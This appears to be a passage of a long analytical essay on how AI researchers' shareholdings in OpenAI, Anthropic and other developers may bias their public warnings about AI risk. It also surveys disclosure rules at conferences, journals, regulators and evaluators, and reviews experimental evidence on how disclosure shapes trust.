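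Testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shows how a stake in a chipmaker can create problems similar to those of a stake in a rival developer. Besides almost $30 billion of OpenAI equity, he had shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras. He had owned them while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on Cerebras chips, and he had argued that OpenAI should buy or merge with the company, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Asked whether this was a conflict of interest, he said he had told colleagues about the investment.

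Brockman also received a share of Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's private investments. The share was worth $10 million in 2017. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Birchall wasn't neutral, since Musk was Altman's rival for control of OpenAI. When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman about his loyalty, he did not accept that he had a greater allegiance to Altman. Birchall was worried about gratitude and friendship, and did not suggest that Brockman would calculate how each decision affected the value of the gift.

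Sutskever also testified that, after removing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. Three Anthropic founders appeared to qualify for OpenAI's 2024 tender offer. If they already held that OpenAI equity at the time, they would have had stakes in both companies. A generous price for OpenAI's shareholders would have made their OpenAI equity worth more and their Anthropic equity worth less, though their Anthropic stakes were almost certainly much larger.

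The same imbalance exists today. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* cites a Forbes estimate of more than $20 billion for each founder's Anthropic shares after the listing. All seven founders used to work at OpenAI, but there seems to be no public figure for how much OpenAI equity any of them still has. If one of them still had $1 billion of it, a warning about OpenAI that raised Anthropic's value by 1% and cut OpenAI's by 3% would add $200 million to that founder's Anthropic stake and take $30 million off the OpenAI stake. A stake in a rival doesn't make much difference unless it is fairly large compared with the main one.

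### Holden Karnofsky's household

Holden Karnofsky has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, a conflict he has had to explain publicly for years. Amodei is Anthropic's president and worked at OpenAI before she helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and he co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

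In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a research post at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, partly because his marriage to an AI company's president made his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions confusing. A reader commenting on his announcement, Karnofsky (2024), *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, objected that the conflict of interest was more alarming if he was going to influence national policy. The reader guessed that he was among the ten or so people who would lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would try to turn the equity into cash.

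Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of the equity. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares' voting rights mattered for how Anthropic was run. He also wrote that selling would do little for his independence, because nobody could call him impartial while he was married to the company's president. He said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect. He did not expect this to reassure everyone. On another occasion he said that the stakes might affect his views, but that people had sometimes guessed wrong when they tried to infer his opinion of a particular company from his marriage.

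His point about impartiality is strong. If Daniela Amodei sold every share, he would still want his wife's company to succeed and be reluctant to attack her decisions, so his conflict is one of loyalty as well as money. The argument about voting rights is weaker than it was in 2024. Since the listing, she has needed to keep only 2% of her shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price, to retain her say in the founders' joint vote.

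Whether the equity would lose value depends on which of his proposals is adopted. A worldwide pause would be the industry-wide shock in the invented example and would very likely cost the couple a great deal. But if Anthropic already meets a safety standard that its rivals would struggle to meet, making that standard compulsory could hurt the rivals and help Anthropic. An honest person in his position could easily overlook this, because he might have favoured the same standard even if he owned no equity.

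The OpenAI equity offsets some of that interest, but perhaps not much. Karnofsky has said that Amodei's 80% pledge did not include any of her OpenAI equity, but he hasn't said how much she holds. The fifth of her Anthropic shares that she has not pledged is worth about $4 billion. If a rule raised Anthropic's value by 1% and cut OpenAI's by 3%, the couple would gain $40 million on those shares, and she would need more than $1.3 billion of OpenAI equity to cancel out that gain.

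Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Mathews and Goldman. He now advises the company on what precautions it must take before it builds more powerful models, so others rely on his judgement about decisions that could cost his household money. In an interview that year, he rejected the common view that AI companies are racing only because each fears the others. He argued that many of them don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic withdrew, they would take its investors and much of its talent, and progress would slow only slightly. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* introduces him as someone with a big financial stake who could not be seen as independent wherever he worked. His argument may well be right, and people with no shares also make it. But it supports a conclusion that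 suits his household's financial interests, though his wish for a worldwide pause does not.

### Researchers who become investors

Some former researchers manage other people's investments in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, predicting very rapid progress towards machines more capable than people. He then started an investment firm of the same name to bet on that forecast.

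A fund manager can have much more at stake than her own savings. Suppose she runs a $1 billion fund with $200 million in AI developers and receives 20% of its profits. A 3% fall in those developers costs the fund $6 million. If the fund is otherwise making money that year, her pay drops by $1.2 million, which is 20 times what the man with $2 million in company A would lose.

A fund manager can also profit from bad news by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price. A frightening essay about AI could therefore make her money. Employees seldom bet against their own employer, and many companies forbid it. Outsiders may not know whether a fund manager has bet for or against a company. US rules require managers with at least $100 million in certain listed securities to publish their holdings every quarter, but the lists can appear up to 45 days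 after the quarter ends, and they omit short positions and most stakes in private companies.

Investors often form their views on AI before they buy shares in developers. A researcher paid in her employer's shares, by contrast, may never have decided that they were a good investment. Someone who starts a fund after predicting rapid progress chooses holdings to match that prediction, so her shares are some evidence that she believes it. But she then has clients to keep and a reputation that depends on the forecast, which could make it harder for her to notice if she was wrong.

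### More neutral between companies, more tied to the industry?

A person who owns shares in several developers has less reason to favour one of them. He may also be more closely tied to the industry, depending on where the extra shares came from. In the table, which extends the invented example, a warning about one company lowers its share price by 3% and raises the other's by 1%, while a warning about both lowers both prices by 3%.

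| Holdings | Warning about A | Warning about B | Warning about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million in A | −$60,000 | +$20,000 | −$60,000 |
| $2 million in A, $1 million in B | −$50,000 | −$10,000 | −$90,000 |
| $1 million in each | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$60,000 |
| $2 million in each | −$40,000 | −$40,000 | −$120,000 |

If the man sells half of his shares in A and buys B with the money, he no longer has a financial reason to favor either company, and an industry-wide warning costs him no more than before. If he keeps all his shares in A and earns another $2 million in B shares, he is just as neutral but loses twice as much from such a warning. People who change employers are usually in the second position, because they keep their old shares and add new ones.

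Holding shares in both companies also makes it more expensive for him to criticise the industry than to criticise one company. With shares only in A, he loses $60,000 whether he warns about A or about the industry. With $2 million in each, he loses three times as much by warning about the industry as by warning about either company. He might then be willing to say that one developer has been careless, but much more reluctant to say that nobody should be building these systems at the present speed. An outsider who saw him occasionally criticise both companies could easily mistake him for someone with no stake in either.

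These figures apply only to a holder who values each dollar equally and has no other ties. Someone whose shares are balanced between developers can still favor one because of friendships or old quarrels. Karnofsky's household has equity in two developers, but his wife is president of only one of them. Sutskever had billions in OpenAI and a new company of his own, but he had also quarreled with Altman.

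Someone with stakes in two developers can still be biased against the others. A holder of equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic could gain from a warning about Chinese models, or from safety rules so expensive that only the largest companies can follow them, because either would protect both of his investments from competition. The warning might be correct and the rules might save lives, but his fairness between OpenAI and Anthropic is no reason to trust him more on either subject.

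## Disclosure rules and customs

Listeners need to know what a researcher owns to work out whether her warning would make her richer or poorer. In most places where AI researchers speak, no rule requires them to disclose this. Where rules exist, they depend on the setting, so a researcher with shares in two developers may have to report them on a government form but not in a television interview.

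### Conference papers and journals

NeurIPS, the best-known machine learning conference, has a fairly broad rule. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to list whoever paid for the work and any financial relationship from the previous 36 months that readers might think had influenced them, however small the sum. Its examples are jobs, stipends, fees and donated hardware. It doesn't mention shares or spouses, though "financial relationships" could easily cover shares.

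Suppose a researcher left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 and kept her OpenAI shares. Until 2029 she would have to name OpenAI in any relevant NeurIPS paper, because it employed her within the previous 36 months. After that, whether she mentions the shares would depend on how she reads the rule. She would not have to list Anthropic separately if she gave it as her primary affiliation, so readers would see that she works there but not how much of its stock she holds.

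Authors add this statement after acceptance, so it can help readers but not the reviewers who decided to accept the paper. To avoid conflicts in reviewing, NeurIPS (2026) uses career histories and does not assign a paper to anyone who has shared an employer with an author in the last three years. Even one-day-a-week consulting counts. People must also declare family and close personal relationships. The rules don't cover shareholdings, so someone who left OpenAI four years ago with several million dollars of its equity could review an OpenAI paper.

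ICML, another leading machine learning conference, also screens reviewers for conflicts, and it suggests in its paper template that authors thank funders and corporate sponsors. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg checked in 2025. They point out that the same authors have to include one whenever they publish in a journal.

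Journals are stricter about shares. Nature's journals treat stock in any company that could gain or lose from publication as a competing interest, and the disclosure form shared by many medical journals has a line for stock and stock options. Neither requires authors to disclose the shares' value. But AI companies announce much of their work in blog posts and preprints, where no editor asks for a disclosure statement.

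### What surveys of the research literature found

Authors hardly ever included a conflict-of-interest statement before NeurIPS introduced its own. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three large machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found three with an explicit statement, although 15 to 20% of the papers with only academic authors included thanks to a company in their acknowledgements. They searched for particular phrases, so they would have missed disclosures worded differently, but they are very unlikely to have missed thousands.

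In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from 14 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. The second row of the table adds people whom those companies had ever employed or supported as graduate students.

| Tie to a technology company | All professors with enough information | Those who had published on AI ethics |
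|---|---|---|
| Research grant or award | 52% (77 of 149) | 58% (19 of 33) |
| Any funding or employment, ever | 84% (125 of 148) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The 97% figure excludes another 16 ethics researchers who had published too little about their funding to classify. If none of them had ties, the figure would be 65%. An internship 20 years ago counts the same as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the four universities, which are elite and close to industry funding, are not typical of academia.

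The title of "The Grey Hoodie Project", by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. They concede that the comparison is imperfect and don't accuse technology companies of planning anything similar. They worry that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that companies like to fund. They have little faith in disclosure, which they think only shows that a problem exists, and would prefer to cut most of the financial ties.

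Bosten and Kleinberg's study is much larger and more recent. They downloaded the papers published at ACL venues from 2000 to 2024, kept 58,687 after cleaning the data, and classified authors' affiliations using lists of brand names and corporate abbreviations such as "Ltd". At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers, and 2.68% came entirely from companies. The share with a company author was 35% at EMNLP, a top conference, and 18% at workshops. Across all venues, it peaked at 36% in 2022.

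These are counts of employers on title pages, which Bosten and Kleinberg treat as conflicts by definition. They leave out a professor who owns OpenAI shares but include a company engineer who writes about Finnish verb endings, even if nothing in the paper could affect her employer. The rate of conflicts from shareholdings could be higher or lower than 27.65%, and nobody can calculate it from published papers because so few authors say what they own. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a short statement or checkbox when authors submit, which would have to ask specifically about shareholdings to catch them.

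### Securities filings and the courts

Securities law requires exact public disclosure of shareholdings, but only from a few people. At a company listed in the United States, directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 10% of the shares must generally report a trade within two business days. Holders of more than 5% must also report their positions. Shares owned by a spouse in the same household usually count.

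Ordinary researchers file no disclosures, even if they are very rich. An employee could own a billion dollars of Anthropic stock and still be far below the 5% threshold. The filings also cover only holdings in the company that makes them, so Anthropic's table of major shareholders doesn't show any stake its founders still have in OpenAI.

OpenAI is still private, and much of what outsiders know about its leaders' investments comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. CNA's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* describes a trial document that listed Sam Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings included $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion energy company, and $633 million of Stripe, a payments company. Altman testified that he had recused himself "on both sides" from a 2024 energy deal between Helion and OpenAI. Greg Brockman also had a stake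 in Helion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*.

OpenAI's board may have known all this and handled it properly, but outsiders got the figures only because Elon Musk sued and his lawyers asked. A journalist writing about the energy deal a few weeks earlier could not have looked them up.

### Government posts and hearings

Officials face the strictest rules, since the law can bar them from decisions as well as make them disclose. An American federal employee may not work on a matter that would affect her finances, or those of her spouse or minor child, unless she has a waiver or the holding is small enough to be exempt. The same ban applies if she is a director of an organisation with a financial stake in the matter. Financial News (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, who used to run the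 US government's safety tests of AI models, as a director while he was still a senior technical adviser at the Department of Commerce. If that advisory role makes him a federal employee, even part-time, the ban would stop him from advising on matters that affect OpenAI's finances, even if he owns no shares.

Senior American officials also publish their assets and those of their spouses and dependent children. They report values in bands, and the top band for an asset that only the spouse owns is "over $1,000,000". If Holden Karnofsky took such a post, his wife's billions of dollars in Anthropic shares could appear in the same band as a $1.1 million holding. Most part-time advisers who must report their assets do so on a confidential form instead.

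Britain publishes less about the value of interests. DSIT, the technology department, requires people it appoints to declare their own interests and those of close family members if these might seem to conflict with their duties. Ian Hogarth, an investor, became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute in June 2023. DSIT's public register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, names the investments that conflicted with the job, in Anthropic and three other AI companies, and says what he agreed to do about them, which included selling his Anthropic shares. It gives his wife's job but doesn't name the companies she invested in, and it gives no values. It also leaves out investments that officials judged irrelevant, so readers have to trust that judgement.

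Some appointments come with even less detail. In August 2026, Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) announced that its new managing partner would stay out of decisions that touched her interests, but did not list those interests. Anthropic gave a similar assurance when the chair of a British innovation agency took a job there, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. A recusal can work in private, but outsiders who don't know what someone owns can't tell when that person should have recused themselves.

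Witnesses before Congress have to disclose less than officials do. The House of Representatives asks them about federal grants, payments from foreign governments, and any role as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. An employee, or a former employee with millions in shares, may have nothing to report. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule of this kind.

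Senators can ask witnesses about their financial interests, but a loosely worded question can get an incomplete answer. In 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI, which left out his indirect stake through Y Combinator. A form that asked about direct and indirect interests would have covered that stake. Letters to Congress can also omit relevant interests. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a paper in one without mentioning that Google had funded it.

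### Outside evaluators

Companies increasingly let outside organisations test their models, and the public relies on these evaluators because it can't see the evidence itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's and would publish its findings. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a commercial partnership with the company, which a ban on equity doesn't cover.

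METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. It doesn't take money from AI companies or their current employees, though it uses a large amount of free access to their models. Apollo Research instead prefers to charge the companies a market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. It doesn't specify whether a spouse's shares count or who decides.

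Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, discloses more about its own finances than about its staff's. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, along with larger paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Epoch also reports there that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, but the page includes nothing about staff holdings.

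OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, as OpenAI was announcing an impressive score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from telling them and that it should have negotiated harder. It now promises to disclose both sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

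Disclosure can also give critics evidence to use against the organisation that discloses. METR volunteered in one of its reports that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees are based. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cited this to argue that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. An evaluator that had not disclosed such ties would have been harder to criticise. The comparison is still fair, because METR now has to judge people some of its staff know well. But accountancy is a large profession, so a firm with a conflict can hand the job to another, while far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model.

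In September the writer Kevin Bass made another attack, alleging that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Moskovitz or his foundations, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors readers can't see. Settling a question like this would take a list of large donors and what they own, which a rule about evaluators' own holdings wouldn't provide.

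### Interviews, open letters and posts

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff at the AI publication from owning AI funds or shares in companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly, but can write about its competitors if the article discloses the spouse's job. This exception is a little odd, since bad news about a competitor may help the spouse's employer.

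The people journalists interview have no duty to disclose their financial interests. A reporter with $500 of stock in an AI company couldn't write the article, but she could quote a researcher who owned $50 million of it and didn't say so. If a reporter asks, the researcher can decline to answer. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon has said that he kept his OpenAI shares but not how many.

Open letters usually print names and employers. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed affiliations but no holdings, and several signatories were anonymous, so readers couldn't have checked their holdings anyway. On forums, disclosure is a courtesy. Karnofsky mentions his wife's job and equity when he writes about AI companies, while others add a line at the top of a post or disclose nothing.

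American consumer law is stricter about praise than about warnings. The Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse a product to disclose any connection that could affect how far others trust them, such as working for the company that makes it. An OpenAI researcher who tells her followers to buy a ChatGPT subscription should therefore mention her job. The guidance doesn't apply if she warns them that ChatGPT's successors may kill them, because she isn't endorsing a product.

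| Setting | Own shares | Former employers | Spouses | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS papers | Not named | Paid work in the past 36 months | Not named | No |
| ICML papers | No specific rule | For choosing reviewers | For choosing reviewers | No |
| ACL papers (2025) | No mandatory statement | No | No | No |
| Nature and medical journals | Yes | Recent ones | Not on the shared medical form | No |
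| US securities filings | Leaders and large holders only | No | Usually, in the same household | Exact share numbers |
| Senior US officials | Yes | Recent pay and continuing benefits | Yes | Wide bands |
| DSIT appointees | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | Not published |
| US House witnesses | No | Only if still a director, officer or adviser | No | Only for grants and foreign payments |
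| METR | Unresolved conflicts | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Apollo Research | Leads to recusal | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Epoch AI | No published staff rule | No | No | Only for Epoch's own funding |
| Interviews, letters, posts | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### How stock analysts and doctors disclose

Securities analysts, who publish advice on which shares to buy, got strict disclosure rules after a scandal. During the internet boom, some publicly recommended companies they mocked in private emails, because their banks wanted those companies' business. In 2003 ten investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases. An American analyst who writes about a company or discusses it on television must now disclose whether she or anyone in her household has a financial interest in it, and what kind,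 such as shares, options or a bet that the price will fall. Her firm must disclose if it owns 1% or more of the company's stock.

An analyst who calls Anthropic overpriced on a news programme must disclose that she owns 100 shares, but a former Anthropic researcher on the same programme can call its models dangerous without disclosing his 100,000. This is mainly because analysts need a licence and work for regulated firms, so they can be fined or suspended. Anyone can be an AI researcher, and requiring a licence to comment on AI would do more harm than undisclosed shares do.

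Since 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report their payments to doctors to the US government, including meals worth as little as about $15. A public website, Open Payments, lists the amounts by name. The total for 2024 was about $13 billion. Because the reports rely on the companies' memory and honesty and not the doctors', outsiders can use them to check what doctors disclose elsewhere. In 2018, reporters from the New York Times and ProPublica used the site to show that José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had left millions of dollars of industry payments out of the disclosures in his journal articles, and he resigned within days.

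AI developers could report their researchers' equity in the same way, since they keep records of every grant. But Open Payments would be a poor model to copy exactly, because it covers shares that doctors and their immediate families own in private manufacturers but exempts shares in listed ones. Under the same rule, every Anthropic employee's holding would have become exempt on 19 November 2026, when the shares began trading and became much easier to sell.

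### How disclosure changes what people say and believe

All these rules are based on the assumption that people who know about a conflict will allow for it sensibly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked 147 students to play a game about the value of the coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study each jar up close, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimator a suggested value.

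Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters disclosed the second group's conflict of interest to only some of the estimators.

| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
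| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and discounted it by $2.67 more than those who didn't know. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more.

The experiment suggests two reasons for the exaggeration. An adviser may inflate her figure because she expects the listener to discount it. She may also feel that she has done her duty by being honest about her pay, and that the listener is now responsible for his own mistakes. An AI researcher who opens every talk by mentioning her OpenAI shares might likewise feel freer to exaggerate, without noticing it.

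Still, the students were strangers guessing about coins, and an adviser who misled someone lost nothing, whereas researchers have careers to protect and colleagues who can contradict them. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked much better in a similar experiment when listeners could pay to punish an adviser who misled them. Researchers face some punishment of this kind in public argument when others can check their claims, such as a benchmark score, but much less for a forecast about the end of the decade.

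Disclosure can also affect listeners in ways that have little to do with the quality of the evidence. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A legislator meeting with a researcher may feel this pressure, but someone reading the researcher's post at home probably won't.

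In an experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), 269 doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, and they discounted rigorous company trials as well as weak ones. Some of that distrust is reasonable, because company trials have misled doctors before. But readers who treat careful and sloppy AI evaluations alike because both come from researchers who hold shares are ignoring the better evidence.

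Disclosure sometimes seems to have no effect. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, and showed authors' conflict statements to half of the reviewers. The two groups gave practically the same ratings. The trial gives little reason to expect different decisions if NeurIPS required its statement early enough for reviewers to read it.

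The most encouraging results concern how people behave before they disclose anything. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda (2020) studied a 2009 Massachusetts law that required drug companies' payments to doctors to be made public. Afterwards, doctors in the state's border counties wrote fewer prescriptions in three classes of drug than doctors just across the border. Few patients look up such payments, so the doctors were probably monitoring their own behaviour.

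For AI researchers, this suggests aiming disclosure rules at people who can still avoid a conflict. An evaluator who knows that her report will list her holdings can sell them or decline the assignment, but someone who earned OpenAI shares years ago and hasn't been able to sell them can only disclose them. Hagendorff and Meding knew about the coin experiment and still wanted conferences to require disclosure statements. That seems right to me, if only for record-keeping, because without the statements nobody could later test whether researchers with shares reach different conclusions.

 

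### Exact amounts or privacy

Someone who discloses only "I own shares in OpenAI" reveals very little, because almost everyone who has worked there could say the same. Disclosing amounts matters most for people with stakes in several companies. In the invented example, a man with $2 million in company A stopped profiting from criticism of company B once he owned about $667,000 of B. The statement that he holds "shares in both" would be true whether he owned more or less than that. Amounts would also distinguish Ilya Sutskever's $7 billion from a junior engineer's $70,000, which a list of company names does not.

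A dollar figure can also mislead. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what his family owned. The same sum would make little difference to a wealthy founder. A researcher who says that OpenAI shares are "most of my savings" may tell her audience more about the pressure on her than one who gives the exact amount.

The British government has treated the value of shareholdings as private even for its own advisers. DSIT received a request about two advisers with shares in the AI company Faculty. Its *Response* (2024) pointed to their published declarations but withheld the value of shareholdings, a home address and banking details as personal data, on the grounds that releasing them would be unlawful and unfair. A researcher who writes one critical post has a stronger claim to privacy than these advisers, who had accepted public roles, and her husband, who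 has written nothing, has a stronger claim than she does.

Publishing someone's wealth can also put them in danger. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom. Shares are much harder to hand over than cryptocurrency, but the family of a 28-year-old with a published fortune of $40 million would still have reason to worry. Fraudsters and foreign intelligence services could use the same information to choose targets.

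A duty to publish exact amounts would also discourage some of the people the public most needs to hear from. Critics would have to reveal their finances to speak, which colleagues with no concerns could avoid by staying silent. Anyone with access to the company's records could use an exact number of shares to identify an anonymous signatory. Some exit agreements have also made the sums confidential, as OpenAI's did until 2024.

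Disclosing stakes in wide bands avoids most of these problems. A researcher could name each developer in which her household has a stake, say whether the stake is worth less than $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, or more, and add whether it is most of what she owns. An ethics officer could see the exact figures for evaluators and government advisers and publish only the bands. One sentence of disclosure would be enough in a forum post.

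## Whether a financial stake weakens a warning

Knowing what a researcher owns doesn't settle how much it matters. In the autumn of 2026, critics dismissed warnings from Anthropic's staff because the staff owned shares, while admirers trusted Jacob Coxon because he had given up his. People then used his OpenAI equity as an argument against him. These reactions assume different things about shares, since owning them can't both tempt people to exaggerate the danger and keep the same people quiet about it.

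### Are the warnings marketing?

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon weeks before the company's listing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw his post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. According to the marketing theory, talk of danger makes AI sound powerful, which leads investors to pay more for the company that makes it. On this view, a speaker who owns shares profits from her own warning, so listeners should discount it.

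Scott Alexander replied to this theory in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He describes several versions. In one, companies hype their products by calling them dangerous. In another, they talk about extinction to distract from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which large companies frighten governments into adopting rules that only large companies can meet. Alexander thinks all of these are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

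There is good evidence that Dario Amodei's concern about AI predates his financial stake in it. He took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Elon Musk called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014, before he had any business in it. The evidence is weaker for Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He started OpenAI ten months later, and the warning may have helped him recruit people for it. A sincere belief from 2013 can also be commercially useful in 2026. The old statements show that these men didn't invent the danger to sell shares, but not why a company repeats the warning now.

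The theory also doesn't easily explain the position of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If claims of danger helped sell shares, LeCun would be giving up money by denying the danger.

A reputation for caution does seem to help a company. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that talking about existential risk helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals for years. But "we are careful" is a much easier message to market than "we may kill you", and the second has clearly caused problems for AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, and the writer Robert Wright discussed the investigation,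 among other events, as a sign of political pressure on the industry. Companies might still hope to benefit if the eventual rules hurt their rivals more, so these events are weaker evidence against the theory that companies warn of danger to achieve regulatory capture than against the theory that they do it for hype.

An individual employee has little to gain from posting a warning, even if her company hopes to benefit from it. One person's post rarely moves a share price, and she risks her job by writing it. The theory that warnings are marketing is much more plausible for a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares and a publicity department than for a researcher who posts on her own account.

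Some harsh critics reject the warnings but don't think money explains them. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accepts that Hubinger and his colleagues mean what they say but thinks they are wrong. He blames an ideology of technological salvation. In his view, the real danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision and with hacking tools, and the companies could stop building them at almost no cost to revenue. That last claim is doubtful. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan in its listing documents, and predicts that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

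### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander's claim about outside experts rests mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, gives the details. In December 2024 the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. About half (51%) put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

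Most of the respondents work at universities, Alexander says, and the survey's organisers think staff at frontier developers are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The sample is therefore useful evidence against the marketing theory, since few respondents can have had much to gain from Anthropic's share price. But the pooled figures can't show that academics and company staff are equally worried, and the public estimates from company staff look higher. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only the next decade and only human deaths, while the survey's median of 10% has no deadline and includes loss of power. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

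People who volunteer a number in public are a poor sample of their colleagues. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 current and former staff of three frontier developers and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on them. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

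For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, deliberately including people from both companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. So the claim that academics are "just as concerned" as company researchers is probably too strong.

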